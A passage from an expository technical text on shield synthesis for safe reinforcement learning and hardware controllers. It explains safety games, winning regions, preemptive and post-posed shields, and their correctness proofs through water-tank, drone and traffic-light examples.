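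q_{i+1} = δ_M(q_i, (f(s_i), a_i)).

Then every q_i must be in F_M. (The original paper writes L(s_i) here instead of f(s_i), which looks like a slip.) Alshiekh and colleagues also assume that F_M contains no state from which every continuation eventually leaves F_M, so the automaton rejects a trace as soon as a violation becomes unavoidable.

The model must allow everything that the real environment can do, but it may also allow things that never happen. Assuming an inflow of up to 3 litres per second would still be sound for this tank, though more cautious. Assuming a maximum of 1.5 litres per second would be unsound, and the shield could then let the tank overflow. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that shielding methods usually take the abstraction as fixed and correct, and proposes repairing false assumptions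 at run time.

### What the model leaves out

The abstraction records which labels can come next, but not how likely they are. In a shield's model of the delivery drone, the wind may or may not push the drone off course, and neither outcome is assigned a probability. One reason to leave out probabilities, according to Könighofer and colleagues, is that there may be too little data to estimate them.

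The shield does not need the probabilities if it must exclude violations completely. A violation of a safety property occurs after finitely many steps, and any finite path of possible steps has a positive probability. So the risk is zero only if no possible path leads to a violation, whatever the exact probabilities are.

The probabilities would matter for liveness. If a door opens with probability ½ in each step, it will eventually open with probability 1. But a model that records only "it may open or stay shut" also allows the trace in which the door stays shut forever. Designers cannot fix this by adding "the door eventually opens" to the abstraction, because an automaton that only has to stay in its safe states can express only safety properties.

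However, the model treats a gust of wind that occurs once in a million flights the same as one that occurs every day. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that this may be overly conservative and use probabilistic models where some risk is tolerable.

The environment's automaton can also leave out rewards, because they don't affect what the environment does next. In the tank, the agent is supposed to save energy, and the heater's consumption depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand. The agent has to learn this relationship, but the shield doesn't need it.

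The observer function then drops every feature irrelevant to the rule, such as temperature in the drone's case. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user writes it as a short Python function that takes the agent's observation and returns the values of the variables in the shield's model. The user must also write the model in a specialised modelling language, except for a family of grid worlds where the software generates it. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that building the model is problem-specific and can take considerable effort.

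### Finite models of infinite environments

The real tank has infinitely many states, since its level and temperature can take any value in a range. The abstraction can still be finite because the observer function gives many states the same label. If the label records only the level in whole litres, all states between 50 and 51 litres have the same label, whatever the temperature, and the shield cannot distinguish them.

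*Uppaal Coshy* (2025) does this for systems whose states are points in a multidimensional space. It divides the space into equal rectangular cells, and the user chooses their length in each dimension. A cell initially counts as safe only if all of it lies inside the safe set. If any point in a cell can reach a neighbouring cell in one step, a sound model has to allow that move from the whole cell.

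Because of this caution, a model with large cells makes the shield forbid more actions than necessary. Suppose the tank's model has ten cells of 10 litres each, and that rising out of the top cell counts as an overflow. The model records only which cell the level is in, so it has to allow for the water reaching the next cell in every step while the valve is open. If the agent opens the valve at 72 litres, the valve has to stay open for three steps. In the model, the water could be in the cell from 80 to 90 litres after one step, in the top cell after two, and over the edge after three. The shield therefore has to forbid opening the valve at 70 litres or more. In reality, three seconds add at most 6 litres, and the published shield, which uses a finer model, forbids opening the valve only above 93 litres. Likewise, a shield built from the coarse model forbids closing an open valve below 30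 litres, though the real level can fall by only 3 litres in three seconds.

With two cells of 50 litres, no shield exists. Once the valve opens, the model allows the water to rise from the lower cell to the upper one and then overflow before the valve may close again. If the valve stays closed, the water could drop to the lower cell and then run out. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) explains that, for grids in general, there may be no controller if the cells are too large, but making them too small produces a model that is too large to handle. The paper proposes changing the coordinates before laying the grid, after which a coarse grid is often good enough.

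The labels can also be too coarse. The three ranges "below 1", "1 to 99" and "above 99" are enough to detect whether the tank has broken its rule, but not to plan ahead. If the shield is given an exact starting level of 50 litres, the level after one step may be anywhere from 49 to 50 litres with the valve closed, or from 50 to 52 with it open. The range of possible levels grows by at least 1 litre in every step, and the label "1 to 99" never narrows it. After at most 99 steps, the range is wider than the safe zone, so the shield can no longer rule out a violation. A shield with thresholds in litres therefore needs finer labels than these.

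The most extreme abstraction has a single safe state and accepts every trace, so it is always sound. It is good enough for the valve's switching rule alone, because that rule concerns only the agent's actions, much as the traffic-light rules concern the controller's own outputs. It is useless for the water level, because it allows a full tank to be empty one step later.

Even a good abstraction can leave out information that the agent has. Suppose the agent can tell that nobody is at home, so no water will flow out. Closing the valve at 2 litres would then be safe, but a shield that tracks only the level has to forbid it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, whose models use ranges of probabilities, prove that a shield built on a finite abstraction is still safe for the real environment. To prove that the agent loses little or no reward because of the shield, they also assume that each possible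 history of labels and actions corresponds to only one history of real states. The tank with whole-litre labels doesn't meet this condition, since levels of 50.2 and 50.7 litres produce the same label.

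## How does a game separate safe actions from unsafe ones?

The specification automaton detects a broken rule, and the abstraction automaton records which labels can come next. The designer has to combine them to find out whether opening the valve now could make an overflow unavoidable two steps later. Alshiekh and colleagues do this with a safety game between two players, the system and the environment. The system wins if play never leaves a given set of safe states, and the environment may do anything that the abstraction allows. An action is safe if the system can still win after taking it.

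### The players and their moves

The game has these parts:

- G = Q × Q_M is the set of game states. Each is a pair (q, q_M) of a state of the specification automaton and a state of the abstraction automaton.
- g₀ = (q₀, q₀,M) is the initial state.
- In each step, the environment picks a label l from L, and then the system picks an action a from A.
- Both automata read the pair (l, a), so δ((q, q_M), l, a) = (δ(q, (l, a)), δ_M(q_M, (l, a))). The δ on the right is the specification automaton's own transition function.
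- F_g ⊆ G is the set of safe game states.

A strategy for the system is a function that gives an action for every game state and label. It is a winning strategy if play stays in F_g whatever labels the environment picks. The winning region W is the set of game states from which the system has a winning strategy. The strategy doesn't need earlier steps as input, because the game state contains everything about the past that matters to the rule or the model.

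"The system" here means the agent and the shield together. The shield determines which actions are available, and the agent takes one of them.

The game treats wind and water as an opponent because the guarantee has to hold even in the worst case. Könighofer and colleagues turn the drone's Markov decision process into a game by removing the probabilities and letting the environment choose among the possible outcomes. For example, if the agent flies north from cell 3A, the environment can move the drone to 3B or divert it to 4B. The agent moves first in each round of their game, whereas the environment moves first in the definition above. This changes only where a round begins, since labels and actions alternate either way.

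### Why behaviour outside the model counts as a win

The set of safe game states is

F_g = (F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M ∖ F_M)).

A game state is therefore safe if the rule is intact or if the environment has done something that the model excluded:

| | Environment fits the model (q_M in F_M) | Environment has left the model (q_M not in F_M) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule intact (q in F) | safe | safe |
| Rule broken (q not in F) | unsafe | safe |

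In the bottom right entry, the system wins even though the rule is broken, because Alshiekh and colleagues require it to work correctly only in environments that conform to the abstraction. The transition functions are complete, so the environment player can pick any label at any time, even one that violates the abstraction. With 50 litres in the tank, it could pick the label for a full tank in the next step. If that counted as a loss for the system, the environment could win from every state in one move, and W would be empty for every interesting rule.

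Suppose somebody tips a barrel of water into the tank and the level jumps from 50 litres to over the rim. Both automata enter their error states in the same step, and the system wins the game even though the tank has overflowed.

The abstraction automaton never returns from its error state, so all game states in Q × (Q_M ∖ F_M) behave alike, and the designer can merge them into a single "paradise state" from which the system always wins. The unsafe states (Q ∖ F) × F_M can likewise become one error state. (The 2017 text gives the merged error states as F × Q_M, which is a slip, since those are states in which the rule is intact.)

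Every action wins in the paradise state, so a shield built from this game permits everything from then on, even if the barrel was a one-off and the model fits again a second later.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) avoids the paradise state by defining the game as a graph that contains only the moves the environment can make. The versions with and without the paradise state give the same safe actions as long as the environment follows the model.

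The paradise state also makes it easy to get the abstraction wrong. The automaton should reject a pair (l, a) only because of its label. If it also rejected "open" at a label that means the valve is jammed, the system could reach paradise by choosing "open" there, and the shield would list an impossible action as safe. The tank example in the original paper comes close to this. Its abstraction pairs each action with the level that results from it, so it rejects "open" with a falling level. If the environment chose the level first, as in the formal definition, the system could respond to any fall with "open" and win immediately. The example makes sense only if the system moves first and the environment responds with a level, which is also how Alshiekh and colleagues discuss it.

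### Working backwards from the unsafe states

The winning region is the largest set W ⊆ F_g such that, for every state g in W and every label l, there is an action a with δ(g, l, a) in W. The definition specifies the largest set because the empty set also meets this condition.

*The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes the standard way to compute the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever. Safe(X) is the set of states from which the system can stay in X for one more step. The computation starts with all safe states as X₀, then computes X₁ = Safe(X₀), X₂ = Safe(X₁) and so on until nothing changes. The sets can only shrink, so this takes at most as many rounds as there are states.

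A naive program goes through the whole game again in every round. On a graph with |V| vertices and |E| edges that takes time O(|V|·|E|), meaning at most a constant times |V|·|E|. Most of this work is repetition, because a state can drop out only if one of its successors has just dropped out. The faster version keeps a counter for every state and label, and works backwards from the states it has removed:

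```
W ← F_g
queue ← all states not in F_g
for every state g and label l:
    count(g, l) ← |A|

while queue is not empty:
    take a state h out of queue
    for every (g, l, a) with δ(g, l, a) = h:
        count(g, l) ← count(g, l) − 1
        if count(g, l) = 0 and g is in W:
            remove g from W
            put g into queue

return W
```

For a state g and a label l, count(g, l) is the number of actions that still keep play in W if l arrives in g. When the count reaches zero, the environment can pick l and the system has no action that keeps play in W, so g must be removed from W.

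Each state enters the queue at most once, so the program handles each transition at most once. There are |G|·|L|·|A| transitions, so the running time is O(|G|·|L|·|A|), which is linear in the size of the game. Cano Córdoba gives the bound as O(|S|·|A|), which is the same bound because his set S has a separate state for each label that the environment may have picked.

The result is correct for two reasons. From any state in the final W, the system can answer every label with a move to a state in W, so it can stay in W forever. From any removed state, the environment can choose a label for which every answer leads to a state the program had already queued. By repeating this, the environment forces play into an unsafe state after finitely many steps.

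Könighofer and colleagues call a removed state "dangerous" if it isn't yet unsafe itself. In the drone's model, 4A is dangerous because the wind can push the drone into the building at 5B whether the agent chooses north or east. They also record the round in which each state is removed. If a state is removed in round three, the environment can force a crash from it within three steps.

In the cliff example, round three also removes the state with speed 5 and 7 free cells, because the car falls on the third step even if it brakes at every step.

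### Reading the shield off the winning region

With W in hand, the rest of the construction is short. The preemptive shield uses the game states as its own states and starts in g₀. Its output and transition functions are

λ_S(g, l) = {a ∈ A : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

δ_S(g, (l, a)) = δ(g, l, a).

The subscript S marks the shield's functions. The output doesn't depend on the agent's action, as the split input alphabet requires. All the planning is done ahead of time by solving the game, so at run time the shield only looks up which actions lead to W.

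When the algorithm stops, count(g, l) equals the number of actions in λ_S(g, l). If g is in W, this count is at least one for every label l, because otherwise the algorithm would have removed g. The agent therefore always has an action to choose from as long as play stays in W, which the next section proves in full.

All of this assumes that g₀ is in W. If it isn't, the environment can force a violation from the start and no shield exists. In that case, Könighofer and colleagues recommend weakening the safety requirements if possible.

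For the post-posed shield, the label and the proposed action arrive together:

λ_S(g, (l, a)) = a if δ(g, l, a) ∈ W, and otherwise a fixed action a′ with δ(g, l, a′) ∈ W

δ_S(g, (l, a)) = δ(g, l, λ_S(g, (l, a))).

Any a′ that meets this condition will do for correctness, and the second line makes the shield follow the executed action, as before.

Bloem and colleagues extracted their hardware shield from a single winning strategy ρ. In state g with input σ, the shield outputs ρ(g, σ) and moves to δ(g, σ, ρ(g, σ)). A single strategy is enough for a machine that has to send one output per step. A preemptive shield made from a single strategy would offer the agent only one action at each step, leaving it nothing to learn. Keeping every action that leads to W gives what Cano Córdoba calls the maximally permissive strategy. He cites a classical result that a safety game has exactly one such strategy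 if the system can win.

The shield can be smaller than the game. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest deleting the states that the shield can't reach from g₀. An agent that takes only listed actions never leaves W, so the dangerous states can also be replaced with a single error state, which keeps δ_S complete.

### A small tank, worked in full

Suppose a tank's level is measured in whole litres. Levels 1 to 7 are safe, 0 means the tank is dry, and 8 stands for any overflow. At each step, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open, and falls by 0 or 1 litre if it is closed. As in the earlier four-state machine, the valve must keep a new setting for one more step.

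The agent chooses an action when it knows the valve state and has just read the level. There are 4 × 7 = 28 of these positions with a safe level. A position is lost if, for every action, the environment can respond in a way that breaks a rule or leads to another lost position.

In the just-opened state, the valve has to stay open. At level 6 the water can then rise to 8, and at level 7 to 9, so both positions are lost. In the just-closed state, the valve has to stay closed, and at level 1 the tank can run dry, so that position is lost too. In every other position, at least one action keeps the water level within both limits for the next step.

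So three positions drop out in the first round. In the second round, the program has to check whether their loss brings down any others:

- At closed-free and level 1, closing could empty the tank. But opening leads to just-opened at level 1, 2 or 3, and none of these is lost.
- At open-free and level 7, opening could cause an overflow. Closing leads to just-closed at 6 or 7, which is fine.
- Just-opened at level 5 leads to open-free at 7 at worst, and the valve can close there.
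- Just-closed at level 2 leads to closed-free at 1 at worst, and the valve can open there.

Nothing more drops out, and 25 of the 28 positions are winning. The shield's whole output function for levels that fit the model is this table:

| Level read | closed-free | just-opened | open-free | just-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | open | open | lost |
| 2 | open or close | open | open | close |
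| 3 | open or close | open | open or close | close |
| 4 | close | open | open or close | close |
| 5 | close | open | open or close | close |
| 6 | close | lost | close | close |
| 7 | close | lost | close | close |

Each entry in the closed-free and open-free columns depends on which states can follow. Opening a closed valve at level 3 leads at worst to just-opened at level 5, which is still winning, but opening it at level 4 could lead to just-opened at level 6, which is lost. Similarly, closing an open valve at level 3 leads at worst to just-closed at level 2, which is still winning, but closing it at level 2 could lead to just-closed at level 1, which is lost.

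A check that looks only one step ahead would permit some unsafe actions. With a closed valve, opening at level 4 leads to a level between 4 and 6, and opening at level 5 leads to a level between 5 and 7. All of these levels are safe, so the check permits opening in both cases. But if the environment adds 2 litres, the level reaches 6 or 7 and the just-opened valve has to stay open for another step, in which the tank can overflow. The check detects the problem only when both actions already break a rule. It makes the same mistake at the bottom of the tank, where it permits closing an open valve at level 2. It agrees with the shield in the other 25 positions, which may be why such checks can seem to work for a long time.

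The shield is no more cautious than this model requires. If the agent opens the valve at level 3 and the environment always adds as much water as it can, the level rises to 5 and then to 7, which is the highest safe level. The valve can then close.

The small tank also shows how a post-posed shield could cause harm if it tracked the agent's proposals instead of the actions it sends. Suppose the valve is closed-free at level 5 and the agent proposes "open". The shield sends "close" instead, and the level stays at 5. If the shield recorded the proposal, it would now be in just-opened and would send "open" whatever the agent proposed next. The level could rise to 7. The shield would then treat the valve as free to switch and send "close", although the real valve had only just opened. Even with a correct table, the wrong update would have put the tank in a lost position within two steps, because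 closing the valve breaks the switching rule and leaving it open could overflow the tank.

### A tank that is too small for its valve

In the seven-litre tank the algorithm is finished after one round of removals. With only four safe levels, 1 to 4, and everything else unchanged, the losses spread:

| Round | Positions that drop out | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | just-opened at 3 and 4, just-closed at 1 | The forced action can break a limit at once. |
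| 2 | closed-free at 1 | Closing can empty the tank, and opening can lead to just-opened at 3. |
| 3 | closed-free at 2, just-closed at 2 | With the valve closed, the level can fall to closed-free at 1. Opening at 2 can lead to just-opened at 4. |
| 4 | closed-free at 3, just-closed at 3, open-free at 3 | Closing can lead to a lost position at level 2, and opening can cause an overflow. |
| 5 | the remaining seven positions | Every action can lead to an overflow, an empty tank or a position lost earlier. |

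No position remains, so this tank has no shield. The round numbers can be checked by playing the game. For example, closed-free at level 4 drops out in round five, and the environment needs up to five steps to win from there. The agent can keep the valve closed while the level falls to 3, 2 and 1. It then has to open the valve, and the level rises to 3. The valve has to stay open, so the level reaches 5 on the fifth step.

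Adding a fifth safe level makes a shield possible, although the agent then has a choice in only one position, open-free at level 3. A shield also exists for the four-litre tank if the valve rule is weakened to allow switching at every step. That shield requires "open" at level 1, permits both actions at level 2 and requires "close" at levels 3 and 4. The water behaves the same under either valve rule, so whether the four-litre tank can be kept safe depends only on which rule applies. A designer who wrote the safety and valve rules separately might miss the conflict between them.

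### The tank from the original paper

For their 100-litre tank with the three-step valve rule, Alshiekh and colleagues report a game with 602 states. The game pairs each state of the specification automaton, which has 6 safe states and an error state, with each state of the abstraction, which has one state for each of 100 whole-litre levels and an error state. That gives 7 × 101 = 707 pairs. Merging the 100 unsafe pairs into one error state and the 7 pairs outside the model into one paradise state leaves 600 + 2 = 602 states.

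Most of these states are winning, but Alshiekh and colleagues show a few that are not. In one of their cases, the level is 3 and the valve is open and free to switch. If the agent closes the valve, the level can fall to 2, then 1, then 0 before the valve may open again. The environment can also keep the level where it is, but the shield has to forbid closing the valve because the model allows the level to reach 0.

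The same arithmetic gives both of the thresholds they report:

- The shield never lets the agent open the valve above level 93. Three steps with the valve open add at most 6 litres, and 93 + 6 = 99 is the highest safe level. From 94 the water could reach 100.
- Once the valve is open, the shield keeps it open until the level is at least 4. The tank loses at most 3 litres in three steps with the valve closed, and 4 − 3 = 1 is the lowest safe level.

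The shield forces a closed valve open only at level 1, even though the second threshold is 4. If the valve is closed and free to switch at level 2, it can safely stay closed for one more step, because the level drops to 1 at worst and opening the valve there never lowers it further.

Playing the game backwards by hand gives nine lost positions with levels from 1 to 99:

| Valve state | Forced steps still to come | Lost at levels |
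|---|---|---|
| opened one step ago | 2 | 96 to 99 |
| opened two steps ago | 1 | 98 and 99 |
| closed one step ago | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| closed two steps ago | 1 | 1 |

They all drop out within two rounds, so the faster algorithm hardly matters here. It would matter in a game where states drop out one at a time over thousands of rounds.

The zones where the shield interferes depend on the flow rates and on how long the valve has to keep its setting, so they don't grow with the tank. In the seven-litre tank, the shield leaves the agent a choice in 5 of the 14 positions where the valve is free to switch. In the 100-litre tank, it leaves a choice in 186 of 198, and the learning algorithm can use all of these to look for the water levels at which the heater needs the least energy.

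## Is the shield correct, and does it interfere as little as possible?

The designer of the 100-litre tank will want to know that no choice the shield leaves to the agent can end in a flood, and that the restrictions in the other positions are necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues prove both for the preemptive shield. The proofs are short because solving the game already establishes most of what they need.

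### Why the rule holds

Take any joint trace s₀a₀s₁a₁… of agent, shield and environment, and let g₀g₁… be the shield's states along it. Each g_i is a pair (q_i, q_M,i) of a specification state and an abstraction state. The initial state g₀ has to be in the winning region W, since otherwise no shield exists. The proof then has three steps:

1. Every g_i is in W. This is true of g₀. If g_i is in W, the agent picks a_i from the list λ_S(g_i, f(s_i)), which contains only actions that lead to W. So g_{i+1} is in W too.
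2. The list is never empty. A state g belongs to W only if, for every label, some action leads from g to W. So the agent has at least one action to pick from, whatever label arrives.
3. The rule holds as long as the model does. W lies inside the set F_g of safe game states. A state with a broken rule (q_i not in F) belongs to F_g only if the environment has also left the model (q_M,i not in F_M). With a sound abstraction, q_M,i is in F_M at every step, so q_i is in F at every step.

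Alshiekh and colleagues write that the specification automaton can reach its error state only after the abstraction automaton does. Strictly, both can reach their error states in the same step, for example if someone tips a barrel of water into the tank.

For a post-posed shield, only step 1 changes. The agent may propose anything, but the shield sends on only actions that lead to W.

The proof doesn't use probabilities, rewards or any property of the learning algorithm, so the guarantee holds throughout training, including the first step, even if the agent tries to flood the tank.

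### Why the shield can't permit more

The same proof would hold for a shield that allowed only one safe action at every step, so minimal interference needs a separate argument. Suppose the shield is in state (q, q_M), reads label l and forbids action a. The shield observes only labels and actions, so it can't distinguish between two environments that have produced the same labels so far. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that is consistent with everything observed and in which allowing action a would create a risk that no later action could remove.

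This environment is a Markov decision process M′ whose states are pairs (q_M, l) of an abstraction state and a label. Under action a, it moves from (q_M, l) to a pair (q′_M, l′) that meets these conditions:

- q′_M = δ_M(q_M, (l, a)), and q′_M is in F_M.
- The abstraction accepts l′ as the next label, meaning that δ_M(q′_M, (l′, a′)) is in F_M for some action a′.

If several pairs qualify, M′ picks one uniformly at random. The observer function maps (q′_M, l′) to l′. M′ thus draws its next label at random from the labels the abstraction allows, so every finite label sequence that the abstraction allows has positive probability when the agent takes the matching actions.

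The shield forbids a only if a leads out of W. From there, the environment player can force a violation within n further labels, for some n, all of which the abstraction allows. At each step, with probability at least 1/|L|, M′ draws the label that the environment player would have picked. Whatever the agent does after a, the probability of a violation is therefore at least 1/|L|ⁿ. Since this is positive, a shield that has to exclude violations in M′ must forbid a.

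In the seven-litre tank, when the valve is closed and free to switch, the shield forbids opening it at level 4. If the agent opened it anyway, the level under M′ would move to 4, 5 or 6 with probability 1/3 each. At level 6 the valve would have to stay open for another step, and the level would move to 6, 7 or 8, again with probability 1/3 each. Level 8 is an overflow, so the tank would overflow with probability 1/9. The agent could prevent this only by closing the valve early, which would break the switching rule.

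### Harmless actions that the shield still forbids

M′ is only one of the environments that fit the abstraction, and the real one may be less dangerous. Suppose the pipe that feeds the seven-litre tank never delivers more than 1 litre per step. Opening the valve at level 5 would then be harmless, because the water could reach level 7 at most before the valve may close again. The shield would still forbid it, even after a million steps without a faster inflow, because its states record only the valve and the level.

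Alshiekh and colleagues claim only that their shield interferes least among the shields that enforce the rule in *every* environment that fits the abstraction. A designer who finds it too strict needs a tighter abstraction, because using the same one more cleverly would not help.

Designers who want to permit very small risks have to give up this notion of safety and, in general, the guarantee that a single most permissive shield exists.

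### One strategy for both types of shield

Alshiekh and colleagues give proofs only for preemptive shields and say the reasoning is similar for post-posed ones. Cano Córdoba restates the result for both. He starts from a shield's *interference set* for a given agent, the set of histories at which the shield interferes with that agent. For a preemptive shield, these are the histories at which the agent, choosing freely, might pick an action that isn't on the list. For a post-posed shield, they are the histories at which the agent might pick an action that the shield replaces.

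A shield is *minimally correct* if it is correct and, for every agent, its interference set is contained in that of every other correct shield. Even a shield that interferes only once fails this test if another correct shield would not have interfered at that point.

In a safety game that the system can win, both types of minimally correct shield come from the maximally permissive strategy ξ. Let s be a game state together with the label that has just arrived, and let ξ(s) be the set of all actions that lead from s to W. The preemptive shield outputs ξ(s). The post-posed shield forwards a proposed action if it belongs to ξ(s) and otherwise sends χ(s), where χ is any winning strategy that picks one action per state. Both shields rule out exactly the same actions, and χ only determines which action the post-posed shield sends in place of a rejected one.

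Cano Córdoba's proof is by contradiction. Suppose another correct shield permits an action a at s that ξ forbids. Then a leads to a state s′ outside W. But an agent that chooses a at s never breaks the rule under the other shield, so s′ lies on a trace of a winning strategy and must be in W, which is a contradiction.

This argument works only if some agent can reach s under the other shield. A shield could steer every agent away from s, permit anything there, and still be correct. The definition of interference sets, read literally, also counts these impossible histories. Restricting the comparison to histories that can occur under the other shield fixes the argument.

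Under this restatement, an agent that already follows the rule in every environment the model allows has an empty interference set, so a minimally correct shield never interferes with it.

Cano Córdoba also argues that his definition handles a case that earlier ones got wrong. His objection to the 2017 journal version of *Shield Synthesis* applies to its informal summary, which is about designs that do not violate the specification, but not to its formal definition. In his example, a trace enters a state from which the environment could force a violation, but the environment happens not to do so. He reads the 2017 definition as requiring a shield to let this trace pass, because the trace never violates the specification. Under the formal definition, however, a trace is "wrong" as soon as it leaves the winning region, and the shield has to leave a trace alone only if it stays inside that region.

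If a rule is not a safety property, there may be no correct shield that interferes as little as possible. Suppose the only rule is that the agent must open the valve at least once, with no deadline. A correct shield has to force the valve open at some step k, because an agent might otherwise keep it closed forever. But another agent might have planned to open it at step k + 1, in which case the shield interfered unnecessarily. A shield that waits longer has the same problem at a later step.

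Interference sets also give every interference the same weight. A shield that replaces a gentle left turn with a gentle right counts the same as one that replaces it with an emergency stop, so minimal correctness doesn't help a designer choose between the two.

### What should replace a forbidden action?

The correctness proof holds for any replacement that leads to W, and the simplest solution is a fixed choice for each situation. But a fixed choice can violate properties that the safety rule doesn't cover. Bloem and colleagues give the example of an arbiter that hands out two resources, where the safety rule requires certain requests to be answered with exactly one. A faulty arbiter grants both every time, and the shield always corrects this to the second resource alone. Every correction is necessary and as small as possible, but nobody ever receives the first resource, which the faulty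 arbiter had granted repeatedly. For such cases, Bloem and colleagues add a condition to the game that if the design fulfils a given set of liveness properties, the shielded system must fulfil them too.

Alshiekh and colleagues suggest asking the agent. Instead of a single action, it submits a ranking (a¹, …, aᵏ), and the shield executes the first action on it that is safe. The ranking may leave actions out, and the shield makes its own choice only if everything on the list is unsafe. If the agent ranks all its actions, this never happens while play stays in W. The post-posed shield then has the same effect as a preemptive one whose agent picks its favourite from the list of safe actions. (Which reward the agent should record for an action that the shield replaced is a question about learning.)

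A ranking helps only if the agent's preferences still make sense under the shield. An agent that learned without a shield may rank an action highly because it leads to a later action that the shield forbids. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use planning to choose the replacement action. They also object that a ranking requires the designer to decide in advance how many actions the agent should propose.

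Their agent uses Dyna-Q, an algorithm that learns a table of expected returns (the Q-table) together with a model of the environment in which it can rehearse. At each step, the shield checks whether the agent's preferred course stays safe for the next N steps. If so, the agent goes ahead. If not, the program does the following:

1. It copies the part of the Q-table that covers states within N + 1 steps.
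2. It rehearses moves in the model, replacing each unsafe move as the real shield would, and updates the copy with the resulting rewards.
3. It picks the best action according to the copy, with an occasional random choice to escape from loops.
4. It passes this action through the ordinary shield before executing it.

The last step preserves the safety proof, but the shield no longer interferes as little as possible, because it may now change a safe action to avoid trouble later. Jin and colleagues do this on purpose, arguing that a shield that waits until the last moment can leave a robot oscillating at the edge of the safe region or stuck there.

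They tested the idea on small grids that changed after training. In one, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. Without a shield, the agent ran into them. With a shield that replaced every unsafe move with "stop", it stood in front of them forever. The predictive shield with N = 0 got caught in a loop, but with N = 1 the agent reached the goal in 1.06 times the minimum number of steps, averaged over several starting cells.

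In the other grid, a gate on the usual route stayed shut until the third step. With the simple shield, the agent waited at the gate and then walked through, which was optimal, while with the predictive shield (N = 1) it took 1.06 times as many steps. Jin and colleagues point out that the simple shield's better result was luck, since a detour is faster if the gate stays shut until step 7 or later.

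The comparison would be more informative if it included a ranked list, because "stop" is about the least helpful replacement for a robot that has to reach a destination. Planning also takes time. In the grid with obstacles, each step took 1.15 seconds with N = 1 and 1.76 seconds with N = 2. The argument that the method finds the best safe route depends on a complete model, obstacles that don't move, and a horizon that covers every state the agent can reach. An obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either test grid.

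A shield can also choose replacement actions without knowing the agent's goal. Cano Córdoba considers agents whose observations arrive late and compares two measures of a state's safety margin. *Robustness* is the smallest number of steps in which play could leave the winning region. *Controllability* is the longest observation delay under which the agent could still stay safe.

Controllability and robustness can favor different actions. In one of Cano Córdoba's grids, the environment and the agent take turns moving a robot, and the shield's information is one step old. The robot's last observed position was three columns from the left and four rows up, and the agent then moved up. Only "up" and "left" are safe. Averaged over the places where the robot might end up, "left" has a slightly higher controllability (74/26 against 73/26), while "up" has the higher robustness. Cano Córdoba proves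 that either measure can exceed the other by any amount. In his grid experiments, choosing replacement actions by either measure tended to reduce the number of later interventions.

### Handing back control quickly

In hardware, the choice of replacement also matters because a shielded circuit receives no signal that the shield has changed its output. The circuit continues as if its original output had been used, so one bad correction can force the shield to overrule later outputs that were good.

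Bloem and colleagues show this with traffic lights at a crossing of two roads, which can again be the highway and the farm road. The earlier rules about green lights apply, but there are no emergency vehicles. A faulty controller gives green to both roads in step 2:

| Step | Controller | Shield A | Shield B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both red | both red | both red |
| 2 | both green | farm road green | both red |
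| 3 | highway green | both red | highway green |
| 4 | highway green | highway green | highway green |

Both shields obey the rules, and neither steps in before it has to, but shield B overrules the controller only once. Shield A's first correction is based on a guess that the intended output was green for the farm road. When the controller gives green to the highway in step 3, shield A has to overrule it again, because green can't switch directly from one road to the other.

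This suggests a different definition of minimal interference. Bloem and colleagues call a shield *k-stabilising* if, once a violation by the design becomes unavoidable, the shield deviates from the design's output for at most k consecutive steps, including the current one. Shield B is 1-stabilising. In the 2015 version, a second violation during these k steps puts the shield into a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its deviations.

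A shield for a learning agent doesn't need this notion in the same way, because the agent observes the state that results from the replacement and chooses its next action from there.

### The monitors and the game

To construct a k-stabilising shield, Bloem and colleagues build several small automata and combine them into one safety game.

The *violation monitor* U reads the inputs and outputs of the design and detects its mistakes. For the crossing, the rules have three safe states: H (highway green), F (farm road green) and B (both red). Suppose the farm road has green, no emergency vehicle is near, and the design gives green to both roads. The monitor uses a subset construction, like the one for formulas, and moves from {F} to the set {F, B}, which covers both outputs that the design may have meant. The next output narrows the set down:

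| Next output, no emergency | Reading | Next set |
|---|---|---|
| highway green | the design had meant both red | {H} |
| farm road green | either is possible | {F} |
| both red | either is possible | {B} |
| both green | neither fits, so this is a new violation | {H, F, B} |

Bloem and colleagues describe the principle as "innocent until proved guilty". The monitor reports a new violation only if no state in its current set is consistent with the output.

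The monitor also has a counter c, which starts at 0. A violation sets c to k, and each later step without a violation lowers it by 1 until it reaches 0. If another violation occurs while c is greater than 1, the monitor enters the fail-safe state and stays there. The monitor counts a violation as soon as the design leaves the winning region of its rules, even if it has not broken a rule yet, because it may be too late for a correction once it does.

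The *deviation monitor* T has two states. It is in t₀ if the shield's last output matched the design's, and in t₁ if it differed.

A third monitor covers rules that engineers have already verified for the design. If the design breaks one of these rules, the shield is allowed to do anything. This makes the shield smaller, because it doesn't have to handle those cases.

The product game runs these monitors side by side with an automaton for all the rules. In each round, the environment picks the design's input and output, and the shield picks a corrected output. The violation monitor reads the design's output, the rule automaton reads the shield's output, and the deviation monitor compares the two. As long as the design keeps its verified rules, a game state is safe if

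- the shield's output has kept all the rules, and
- the deviation monitor is in t₀ whenever c = 0.

The second condition stops the shield from deviating outside the recovery period. The program first solves this game for k = 1. If the shield can't win, the program tries k = 2, and so on.

With k = 1, the shield's only good move in the game is to turn both lights red when the farm road has green and the design gives green to both roads. If the shield kept the farm road on green, the design could give green to the highway in the next step. The monitor would accept this, c would drop to 0, and the shield would have to pass on an output that breaks the rules. Turning both lights red avoids this problem because every permitted output can follow it.

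Bloem and colleagues' program found a 1-stabilising shield for the full traffic-light rules in a fraction of a second. After optimisation, the circuit had 41 logic gates and 5 one-bit memory cells. A shield for only the two rules that need no memory took three gates. They also planted two bugs in a traffic-light controller from a textbook. One switched the green light straight from the farm road to the highway if the last car left at a rare moment, and the other turned only the highway light red for an emergency vehicle. In their test run, the shield corrected each error by turning both lights red for a single step.

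### What the construction costs

Bloem and colleagues bound the time to compute a k-stabilising shield by

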